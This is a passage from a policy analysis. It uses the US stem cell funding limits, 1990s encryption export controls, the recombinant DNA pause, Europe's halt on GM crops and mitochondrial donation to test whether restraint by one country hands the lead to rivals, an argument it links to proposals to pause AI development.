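States stepped in partly because they feared that scientists and biotechnology firms would leave. California led with Proposition 71, a ballot measure to fund the research, and Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey also began funding it in 2005 or 2006. In 2007, states provided $250 million, according to Vakili and colleagues. From about that year, the number of papers rose sharply in the states that had started early and fell in those that never funded the research. California accounted for 30% of American papers.

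State money came too late to start the recovery, though. American output began to recover in 2004, but no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, when opponents were still fighting California's programme in court. Private money and foreign partners probably started the recovery, and the states then sustained it.

The number of papers Americans wrote with colleagues abroad dipped in 2001 and then held up, while the output of all-American teams fell. Americans also chose their partners with the rules in mind. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans worked with scientists in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Reliance on foreign partners was strongest in making new stem cell lines, where 70% of American papers had a foreign co-author, against 23% in RNA interference.

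Such joint papers fall between substitution and relocation. A foreign laboratory could do the step that the U.S. government would not fund, but the American collaborators shared the results and kept their skills up to date.

### Countries with tighter limits

Countries with flexible rules produced 54% of human embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 37–43% of papers in the two comparison fields. These figures suggest that their gain came mainly at the expense of constrained countries such as Germany, France and Italy, which produced 11% of the human embryonic stem cell papers and 25–28% of those in the comparison fields. The American share was no lower than in the comparison fields.

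German law forbade scientists to make new embryonic stem cell lines and let them use only imported ones that dated from before 2002. Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell researcher in Bonn, told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that he thought about taking his work elsewhere "every day". Germans contributed to 4% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells but 7–8% in the comparison fields. New money could make up for the American funding limit, but German scientists could not legally make new lines even with private donations.

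Law may not explain the whole contrast. Levine found that Japan and France also lagged in RNA interference, so the way those countries organise science may also play a part. Vakili and colleagues class Japan as constrained, while Furman and colleagues class it as permissive. Japan allowed the research, but bureaucratic hurdles reportedly slowed it down. Excluding Japan makes little difference, as the remaining constrained countries still had only about 7% of the field, compared with 15–19% of the other two fields.

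### Did other governments see an opening?

Dominique McMahon, whose thesis Vakili and colleagues quote, interviewed people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several in each country told her that the field was strategic to enter because countries such as the United States were hesitating.

This is good evidence of a motive, but it does not show how much extra work followed. Singapore and Israel look like the clearest winners. In Levine's figures, Singapore's share of stem cell research was 8.8 times its share of all biology, and Israel's was 6.5 times. Yet the four countries that most exceeded expectations had all long supported the field. Tan (2005), in *Science Star over Asia*, traces Singapore's work to 1994. Furman and colleagues found that few countries made radical changes to their own policies at the time of Bush's decision or because of it. Much of the foreign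 ambition therefore predated the American limit.

### The dispute of 2012

The argument about American decline returned after the policy had ended. *The Race Is On* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012), whose team included both researchers who had raised the alarm in 2006, reported that publication by American laboratories had slowed relative to foreign ones in 2008–2010 and had fallen in the final year. It suggested that the old restrictions were still having an effect.

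Löser and colleagues rejected this. In their count, the American share was 41.2% in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. They thought the two teams had probably included different papers, and three years were too few to reveal a trend. Their evidence is stronger on whether the American share fell, because it covers ten years and counts only original experiments, but weaker on whether the policy did harm, since the share might have risen without the policy.

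They also objected to RNA interference as a comparison field, arguing that any competent laboratory could adopt it, whereas stem cell research needed scarce material and special training. The criticism is fair, but it may not help their case. A technique that is easy to adopt will spread abroad quickly and reduce the American share, so comparing stem cells with it could make the shortfall in stem cells look too small.

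### Apparent leads in South Korea and Japan

South Korea seemed for a time to have overtaken every other country. In February 2004, Hwang Woo Suk's team at Seoul National University announced that it had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Four months later, the 58 senators listed South Korea among the new leaders. In May 2005, the team reported 11 stem cell lines made with patients' skin cells, which raised hopes of transplants that the body would not reject. As late as September 2005, Tan presented the work as a sign of Asia's growing strength in science.

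That December, one of Hwang's co-authors said the second paper was a fabrication, and in January 2006 the university found that the first was too. Anyone who had judged the race in mid-2005 by the most advanced capability would have credited South Korea with a lead that did not exist. Its real strength was more modest. It published 5% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells and 2–3% of those in the comparison fields.

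In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University made mouse skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007, it announced the same result with human cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, requires no embryo, and Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for the work. He had found a different route, in a country where embryo research was also difficult, rather than taking over work that the United States had dropped. A group at the University of Wisconsin also announced reprogrammed human cells in November 2007, so Japan had little or no lead in time on the human version.

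Löser and colleagues report that American groups published 67% of the papers on reprogrammed cells in 2008 but only 49% in 2011, although the US government had never restricted this field. They think early American successes made the field popular in other countries. If Bush's funding limit had covered reprogrammed cells, its critics would probably have blamed it for the decline.

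## Cryptography: counting foreign substitutes and scoring forecasts of lost markets

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption products, although American companies could make and sell encryption of any strength at home. Foreign companies could supply the customers American companies had to turn away, and the American software industry warned for years that these competitors would take over the market. Unlike the stem cell policy, which limited research funding, these rules limited sales, so the case mainly tests whether a rival that fills a gap in the market goes on to take the lead.

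### What the rules barred, and why

An encryption key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an attacker can try every possible key. Each additional bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, and so many 128-bit keys that no computer could try them all. In the early 1990s, the State Department generally let companies export commercial products only with keys of up to 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The department made some exceptions for banks and for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which could receive 56-bit products.

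The main reason was espionage. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the government gathered intelligence from foreign communications, and that widespread encryption would have made this harder. Police and prosecutors had the same worry about wiretaps.

Officials defended the policy at a June 1999 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, admitted that a determined terrorist could get strong encryption anyway. Both worried that everyone would one day use strong encryption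 by default. A foreign product with few users did little damage to their policy, so they cared more about how many people used such products than how many existed.

The government relaxed the rules in three main steps:

- **Late 1996.** Commercial encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a "key recovery" system within two years. Such a system keeps a spare key with a third party, from whom the police can obtain it.
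- **1998.** The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let companies sell stronger ones to more kinds of customer, including insurers and hospitals.
- **January 2000.** After a technical review, companies could export keys of any length to private customers everywhere except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. Retail products could go to foreign governments too.

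The 56-bit limit was already out of date when it became general. Jim Bidzos, the former head of the American encryption company RSA Data Security, testified at the same hearing that a group of companies and volunteers had broken a 56-bit message in 22 hours and 15 minutes in early 1999. By then, internet customers were asking for 128 bits.

Other major producers also controlled encryption exports, so the restraint was not wholly unilateral. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, agreed that governments should review exports of the stronger products. But German companies knew they would eventually get a licence, whereas American ones often did not. Bidzos also pointed out that Israel and South Africa, which both exported strong encryption, had not joined the arrangement.

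### The foreign availability test

American export law has a formal test for whether foreign substitutes make a control pointless. Under the four criteria in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a substitute must actually be available, come from outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a company that claims foreign availability should supply as much evidence as it can, including the foreign maker's production or sales figures.

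President Bill Clinton exempted encryption from this test in November 1996. His order, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *EO 13026* (1997), allowed the Commerce Department to consider foreign products but did not require it to act on what it found. Clinton told Congress that American exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The White House added that examining the question publicly could expose classified information. The test is still a useful standard because it requires evidence of the quantity and quality of foreign products as well as their existence.

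The best-known evidence is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey by George Washington University and the security company Network Associates. The researchers searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, asked for information on mailing lists, and added what they found to a database that went back to 1993. By May 1999, the database held 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms the researchers classed as strong, meaning they allowed keys much longer than 56 bits. The United Kingdom made the most products (139), followed by Germany (104).

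Applied to the survey, the four criteria give a mixed result:

| Criterion | Evidence from Hoffman and colleagues | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | They bought some products through ordinary channels and downloaded many others | Yes |
| Source outside the US | Makers in 35 countries, though American companies had bought or financed some foreign firms | Mostly |
| Comparable quality | They judged foreign and American products to be equally good on average | Probably, for the better products |
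| Sufficient quantity | No figures for sales or users | Not shown |

The survey's main weakness is that it doesn't report quantities. Its questionnaire asked makers how many units they had sold, but the question was optional, and the published results contain no totals. A program with a dozen users counts the same as one with a million. In 1998 the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, an advisory group that included industry representatives, warned that counting foreign products was not an accurate way to measure the effect of the controls, though it thought the controls did real harm. Hoffman and colleagues reprinted that warning in their appendix.

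Some of the increase of 149 products in 17 months came from researchers finding existing products rather than from companies launching new ones. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six when the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996. Demand for encryption was also rising everywhere as the internet grew, and the survey had no comparison group to separate this from the effect of American rules.

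The researchers counted 805 foreign products in 1999 but did not recount American ones. The 1997 survey had listed 963 American products, 59% of the world total of 1,619. Comparing the 1999 foreign count with the 1997 American count would overstate the foreign share, because the number of American products had probably grown too.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of companies and campaigners that wanted the controls lifted, helped to fund the survey. This is a reason to check the survey's interpretation more than its count, since anyone could look up the products. Foreign sellers did use the controls in their marketing. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised long keys and no export restrictions, and several others presented American products as deliberately weakened. These advertisements show what sellers thought would persuade buyers, but not how many buyers switched.

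### American software still dominated in 1996

The government's own study reached a more reassuring conclusion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*, the White House ordered the study in late 1994 after the industry complained that the controls hurt sales without helping national security. The Commerce Department and the NSA wrote it together and released a censored version in January 1996. Banisar (1996), in *EPIC*, reproduced the summary for a privacy group that was suing for the full text.

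The study divided the market into general-purpose software, such as word processors and databases, and specialised security software. In general-purpose software, 75% of the products on sale abroad were American, and so was every product the Commerce Department found with encryption features. Foreign companies were serious competitors only in security software, where buyers often preferred a local supplier who could adapt the product to their needs. That preference would have helped British, German and Israeli companies even without American controls. Encryption made up only 1–3% of the software market at the time.

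The Commerce Department also looked at 31 countries. Sources in 14 said the controls limited American market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. In most countries, the American share was keeping pace with demand. Sources in Switzerland, Denmark and the United Kingdom reported a decline and blamed the controls.

The NSA tested 28 foreign encryption products and found some to be less secure than advertised. This helped American companies less than one might expect, because customers could not measure security and relied on sellers' claims. A weak foreign product advertised as using a 56-bit key could outsell an American product accurately labeled as 40-bit.

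The NSA had as much interest in keeping the controls as the software industry had in ending them, and outsiders could not check the parts of the government study that it censored. But the two studies disagree less than their sponsors did, because Hoffman and colleagues counted the foreign products available, while the government looked mainly at which companies were making sales. Foreign companies could offer hundreds of products and still have a small share of the market. The government's findings date from 1995, before most of the growth in online commerce, so they cannot rule out later losses.

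### The companies that gained

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, was the strongest example of a foreign firm that profited from the controls. German banks wanted to offer their services online, but the export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold the banks software that gave customers 128-bit encryption. By September 1998, it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to the presidential advisory group, which did not explain how it had measured the market.

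Encryption brought in no more than 10% of Brokat's revenue. The advisory group thought this made the case more alarming, because Brokat had used encryption to win much larger contracts for banking software. If other foreign companies did the same, American companies could lose sales of whole systems because of controls on a small component.

But Brokat's software worked with American browsers rather than replacing them. It "topped up" their encryption for the length of a session, in the company's phrase, so bank customers kept using their Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product that passed web traffic through its own 128-bit programs. Foreign companies supplied the encryption that American companies could not export and designed it to work with American browsers.

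Brokat's lead ended when it filed for insolvency in late 2001, less than two years after the United States lifted most of its controls. Baltimore joined the FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest listed companies in 2000, lost nearly all its value soon afterwards, and sold its main business in 2003. Both companies lost a selling point when the controls ended, but the collapse of internet shares ruined many companies that had never sold encryption, so these two failures do not prove that either company had depended on American restraint.

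Thawte, a South African company, sold digital certificates, which confirm that a website belongs to the organisation it appears to represent. In December 1999, the American market leader, VeriSign, agreed to buy Thawte for $575 million. VeriSign's chairman, Bidzos, had warned the Senate about foreign competitors six months earlier. Thawte's founder and South Africa gained from the sale, but Thawte's market share passed to an American company.

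Only Check Point, an Israeli company, kept a strong position. It led the world market for firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, with a 23% share in 1997, and it is still a large independent company. American export rules explain little of this success. Customers bought Check Point's products mainly as firewalls, and in early 1999 the company made 45% of its revenue in the United States, where its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

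These four companies are famous because they did well for a time, so they are not representative of the hundreds of others in the survey. Of the four, only Brokat clearly both filled a gap left by American companies and gained a leading market share, which it later lost.

### Relocation by American companies

Some American companies got around US export rules by working abroad. They could not send their own encryption technology to a foreign factory, because that also counted as an export. Hoffman and colleagues report that RSA, Sun Microsystems and PGP instead bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, so that the products could ship from countries with looser rules. In January 1999, RSA announced a new operation in Australia to serve customers worldwide. It hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Brisbane programmers who had already written a widely used free encryption library.

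Other companies made informal arrangements with foreign partners, who combined their own encryption with American applications. According to the advisory group, German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies all benefited. These arrangements were legally risky for the American companies but not in themselves illegal.

RSA's Australian products counted as foreign by country, but an American company owned them, so they are a case of relocation. The partnerships were closer to substitution, because the foreign partner kept the skills and part of the income. Nobody has worked out how many of the 805 products belonged to each group. In both cases, the work moved outside American control, which defeated the purpose of the policy even when American companies lost nothing.

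### Lost sales and the $60 billion forecast

American companies lost sales, but it is hard to say how many because companies rarely record orders they never tried to win. The Commerce Department sent questionnaires to 206 software companies and other interested parties, and 36 makers of encryption software completed them. According to the summary Banisar published, only one could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale because the government had refused a licence.

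That number understates the damage, since most companies never applied for a licence. Larger companies made a second, weaker version for export or put weak encryption in everything. Many small security companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold only in the United States and turned away foreign customers. Some general-purpose software companies also put off adding security features. The export rules therefore weakened or delayed some products sold at home, although the government found plenty of strong encryption on the American market.

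The workarounds also led to lost sales. David Aucsmith of the chipmaker Intel told the Senate Commerce Committee that Lotus Notes, an American email and office program, lost a major sale to the Swedish government after the Swedish press discovered its key-recovery feature.

The industry's most dramatic forecast was that American companies could lose up to 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer system sales in 2000, or $60 billion. Representative Bob Goodlatte, who was sponsoring a bill to relax the controls, gave that figure at the 1999 hearing, along with 200,000 lost jobs. He attributed it only to "one noted study".

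Encryption sales alone could not have accounted for such a loss. Bidzos put 1997 world sales of packaged software at $135.4 billion. If encryption made up 1–3% of that, the world encryption market was worth $1.4 billion to $4.1 billion. The forecast therefore depended on customers rejecting entire computer systems because the encryption was too weak, which was the effect Brokat had exploited.

There is little sign that this happened on anything like the predicted scale. Bidzos wanted the controls lifted, yet his written testimony credited American companies with 70% of the world software market. The foreign winners were also small. Check Point's revenue in the first quarter of 1999 was about $44 million, or roughly $175 million annualized, which is 0.3% of $60 billion. The forecast would have required more than 300 companies of that size, all earning their entire revenue from sales that American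 companies had lost.

The forecast was never fully tested, because it assumed that the controls would continue and the government lifted most of them two weeks into 2000. Supporters could argue that the worst losses were still to come as online trade grew. But American companies had worked under strict limits for most of the 1990s, and a loss of nearly a third of system sales in 2000 should have been well under way by 1999. Nothing that happened supports the forecast, and it was probably far too high.

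Nobody measured the sales that American companies gave up, so a substitution ratio cannot be calculated, and the substitution premise remains unresolved for the market as a whole. The ratio may have been high in European internet banking, because banks that wanted strong encryption had to buy it from someone other than an American exporter.

### Whether leadership moved

The United States kept the largest share of the software market throughout, so premise 3 fails on that measure. The evidence is weaker for specialised security software. Foreign companies led in firewalls and in European internet banking, but no source gives national shares of the whole security market before, during and after the controls.

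By 2000, American researchers had clearly lost any monopoly on the mathematics behind the most advanced encryption, but the export rules may have had little to do with it. When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, the work of two Belgian cryptographers. But in 1990, researchers in Switzerland had already published IDEA, one of the strong algorithms in the 1999 survey. Hoffman and colleagues, who were critical of the controls, wrote that this was "not a case of the technology slipping away", because many countries already had the expertise.

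The controls could still have slowed American research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules treated giving encryption software or technical data to a foreigner as an export, so a researcher who discussed new work without a licence at a conference in the United States risked severe penalties. No study has estimated how much research the rules discouraged.

A later survey allows a rough check on whether the foreign gains lasted. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, of which 546 (63%) were foreign, compared with 41% in 1997. The two surveys used different methods, and the later one included many free programs by volunteers. Even if the increase is real, most of the years between the surveys came after the United States had lifted its main restrictions. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the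 2016 list.

Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey showed that the controls put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. A count of products cannot show that, and their results give no sign of lasting harm. The United States still made 304 encryption products, far more than second-placed Germany's 112, and its products were the most widely used.

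## Genetic engineering: tracing where restricted work went

Genetic engineering changes an organism's DNA directly instead of through breeding. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have restricted several branches of it because they feared new diseases, damage to the environment or changes that children would inherit. These restrictions mostly limited the research itself or its use at home, so they resemble a pause in AI development more closely than the American encryption rules, which limited sales to foreigners.

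### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein that an added gene encodes.

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was the first to hold back. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later, John Morrow, a student in the same laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to put frog DNA into bacteria, the first time anyone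 had cloned animal DNA this way. Berg learned of the work only after it was finished, and was upset that his group had lost its claim to being first.

This was a small-scale example of the company argument. Berg's group held back and lost its lead to close colleagues, although those colleagues did not do the experiment that had caused the alarm. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns.

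The wider pause began on 26 July 1974, when Berg, Cohen, Boyer and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have
- linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria

The letter also advised caution, but not a halt, in experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium. Premise 1 of the race argument, that rivals make no matching promise, was therefore false for most of the pause.

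In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. The NIH turned these into federal guidelines in mid-1976. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, dates the return to normal research from the guidelines, which makes the pause two years long. Related techniques advanced quickly during the pause. Researchers at Harvard and at Cambridge University developed much faster ways to read DNA, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an artificial gene from chemicals.

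The guidelines set four levels of containment. P1 required little more than ordinary laboratory practice. P4, which applied to natural human DNA, required the equivalent of a military germ warfare laboratory. The rules bound only federally funded research, but companies generally followed them too.

### A local moratorium in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the federal government. Harvard wanted to build a higher-security laboratory there, and in the summer of 1976 the city council held hearings on whether the research would endanger the public. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by four months. Time's *Doomsday* describes the moratorium as a halt to P3 research (the second-strictest containment level) that Harvard and MIT agreed to.

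A board of residents with no experience of biological research studied the question and recommended that the work continue. In February 1977, Cambridge City Council allowed it under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones, including a written manual of procedures and compulsory safety training.

The city extended its rules to private companies in 1981, when the biotechnology company Biogen was planning to move in. Biogen had said it would be happy to follow the federal guidelines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. It opened its first American facility in the city in 1983, and some 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day (2026) that clear local oversight helped attract Biogen. He has an interest in saying so, and being close to Harvard and MIT was probably a stronger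 attraction, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

### The race to make human insulin

In the 1970s, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Three American groups were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Teams led by Walter Gilbert at Harvard and by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF wanted to copy the insulin gene from natural genetic material, because they would also learn how genes work. Boyer, who had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976, hired chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the gene artificially.

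Federal guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning natural human DNA, and hardly any such laboratories existed outside the military. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech needed only minimal precautions and could work in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco.

| Team | Source of the human gene | Where it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, funded by Biogen | Natural genetic material | Porton Down, a British military laboratory | Failed after contamination |
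| UCSF, funded by the drug company Eli Lilly | Natural genetic material | A Lilly facility in France | Failed, partly because of contamination |
| Genentech and City of Hope | Chemical synthesis | California | Succeeded on 24 August 1978 |

Gilbert had already made bacteria produce rat insulin in the United States. To do the same with human insulin, he flew his team to England with "a laboratory in a kit", as he put it in the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. They had one month at Porton Down, where they had to shower and change all their clothes whenever they entered or left the laboratory. Stern recounts that they discovered their material was contaminated only after doing much of the work, and had no time to start again. The Cambridge moratorium had ended more than a year earlier, so they made the trip because of the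 federal P4 requirement.

The UCSF researcher Axel Ullrich went to France because its containment rules were slightly looser, but his material became contaminated on the way. Even if the experiment had worked, he would have finished after Genentech, and during his stay he decided to take a job at the company.

Historians disagree about how much the rules affected the result. Yi argues that without Asilomar, Genentech might not have won. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Boyer had also seen the rules disrupt another project. In 1977, the UCSF team had to destroy its first bacteria carrying the rat insulin gene because it had used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified.

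Stern gives more weight to Genentech's focus. The university teams also had students to train and scientific questions to answer, while Genentech had one product to make. He thinks that if the work at Porton Down had succeeded, it would have done so at about the same time as Genentech's and been much further from a usable drug. The two explanations are compatible, since the rules gave Genentech a reason to choose synthesis and its focus helped it finish.

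The restriction helped one American group against two others. The restricted work moved to Britain and France for a few weeks and failed, and neither country gained a rival insulin programme from it. Eli Lilly, the leading American insulin maker, signed an agreement with Genentech and brought the insulin to market.

### Did the pause cost the United States its lead?

The other main competitors copied the American precautions instead of exploiting them. In *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) reported that Japan, West Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland had all adopted guidelines modelled on the American ones. By then the United States had relaxed its guidelines so far that they were the least restrictive of the six countries', and American scientists did more than 85% of their recombinant DNA work at the lowest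 containment levels. Japan had the strictest rules. Companies there needed government permission to grow more than 20 litres of engineered cells, and only six had obtained it.

Britain did let companies produce insulin and interferon, another medical protein, at a lower containment level than the United States did, which gave it one advantage. The comparison also relies mainly on written rules, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that foreign officials had more discretion in enforcing their rules.

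A different American law gave companies a stronger reason to move work abroad. The United States banned the export of drugs that its regulator had not yet approved, even to countries that had approved them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, drug companies built foreign factories partly to avoid this ban, and Genentech argued that it would have to hand its production methods to foreign partners because it could not ship them the product. This relocation and technology transfer resulted from the export ban, not from the pause.

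By 1983, American companies led the world in commercial biotechnology. Private investment in the United States exceeded $1 billion that year, and venture capital had financed more than 100 new firms since 1976, while few such firms existed elsewhere. Eisner reported in *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* that the Office of Technology Assessment still called the United States the front-runner when it looked again in 1991. Premise 3, that the rival gains the lead, therefore fails. The substitution ratio is impossible to estimate because every capable rival was under similar restraint, which leaves no unrestrained country for comparison. The case is good evidence that a leader can keep its position through a short, shared pause, but it provides little evidence of what rivals would have done if the Americans had stopped alone.

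### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Europe's restraint on genetically modified (GM) crops lasted much longer, and its main competitors did not join it. European scientists had helped pioneer the technology. In 1983, a group in Ghent, Belgium, was among the first to put foreign genes into plants.

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, though no law ordered the halt. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003, and the halt ended in May 2004 when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. The EU did not approve a new crop for planting until March 2010, when it allowed Amflora, a potato that the German chemical company BASF had designed to produce industrial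 starch.

GM research in the EU fell sharply. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that notifications of field trials dropped by 76% between 1998 and 2001. In its survey, 61% of private-sector respondents said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, and they blamed unclear rules and an uncertain market.

American research did not surge in response. The US Department of Agriculture counted 1,194 authorisations for field releases in 2002, but an average of about 800 a year over the following decade. The American and European counts are not directly comparable, because one authorisation can cover several sites, but the trend does not suggest that the United States absorbed the trials Europe had lost.

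The planted area shows how early the United States had taken the lead. These figures come from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops and publishes the most widely used global estimates:

| Million hectares of GM crops | 1998 | 2004 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.5 | 47.6 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| European Union | about 0.02 | about 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| World | 27.8 | 81.0 | 170.3 | 190.4 |

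American farmers already had 74% of the world's GM area in the year the European halt began. Their area kept growing, but their share fell to 38% by 2019 as Brazil, Argentina and other countries adopted the crops. Most of this growth had little to do with Europe. A Spanish or French farmer who could not plant GM maize planted ordinary maize instead, which gave farmers in Iowa no reason to plant more GM maize.

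European resistance even held back some American work. In 2004, Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, largely because farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. In that case, restraint in a large market reduced a rival's output instead of increasing it.

In the best-known company departure, BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, in January 2012. It closed two smaller European sites and cut about 140 jobs in Europe, but kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians.

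BASF moved only part of the work across the Atlantic. It continued developing crops for the Americas, including drought-tolerant maize with Monsanto, but it stopped developing products meant only for Europe, such as Amflora, and that work went undone. A German company still owned the research that moved, although American universities and suppliers gained from having it nearby. In 2018, the German company Bayer took over Monsanto, and BASF bought much of Bayer's own seed business. Bayer's takeover put a leading GM seed company under German ownership, but most of the crops and much of the research stayed in the Americas.

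### Separating the law from consumer demand

BASF's explanation leaves open whether European companies would have done much better under permissive rules. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well until public alarm grew in 1998. By the end of 1999 it was off the shelves, though still legal. Amflora also had legal approval, but farmers planted very little of it before BASF gave it up.

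GM crops met less resistance when shoppers did not encounter them directly. Europe imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM, and feeds it to animals. Meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label, so consumers rarely notice the GM feed.

The clearest evidence that the law had an effect comes from an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the halt. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of it in 2007, and the area fell to zero after France banned it in early 2008. In Spain, where it remained legal, the area grew from about 75,000 hectares in 2007 to 137,000 in 2013. Many French farmers would probably have kept planting it too, since they had chosen to plant it until the ban.

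So the law was decisive for animal feed, but public opposition would probably have kept most GM food off the shelves even without it. The effects of the law and the opposition are hard to separate completely, because governments passed the laws partly in response to that opposition.

### European crop rules up to 2026

Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the planting of an approved GM crop without giving a scientific reason, and 17 did so across their whole territory in the first year. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign genes. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fall under the GM rules, while the United States was already allowing many of these crops without a full review.

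The EU then began to loosen its position. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a regulation that exempts gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced similar ones. The exemption excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides, and crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the older rules. The regulation applies only two years after it enters into force, so European farmers cannot use the exemption before 2028.

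These changes will help companies catch up in gene editing, but they come more than 25 years after the halt began. Europe remains weak in planted area and field research, but it had never led in planted area, and most of the growth in the Americas would have happened anyway. Under the test, Europe lost its place near the front of plant research because of its own cut, with little substitution by rivals and some relocation.

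### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. In the method used in Britain, they remove the main DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the main DNA from the mother's fertilised egg.

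In the late 1990s, doctors at a New Jersey clinic had already tried a simpler version, injecting material from donor eggs into the eggs of women with fertility problems. Some of the resulting children carried mitochondrial DNA from the donor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, told clinics in 2001 that they needed its permission, and the work stopped.

Since December 2015, Congress has used a clause in the annual spending law to forbid the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose DNA has been changed in a heritable way. The clause does not ban laboratory research, and a group in Oregon that pioneered one of the main techniques in monkeys has continued to study human embryos using private money.

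Britain's Parliament had voted to allow mitochondrial donation in February 2015, ten months before the American clause. The regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. In July 2025, the Newcastle team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that seven of the 22 women who had begun treatment had given birth to eight children. All eight were healthy at the time. Most had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA at birth, and the highest level was 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease.

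The American restriction cannot have caused the British programme, which grew out of more than a decade of research and public consultation in Britain. But it did move some work abroad. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, arranged for a patient's embryo transfer in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016, before Britain had licensed anyone. In 2017, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have also used the procedure, mainly to treat infertility.

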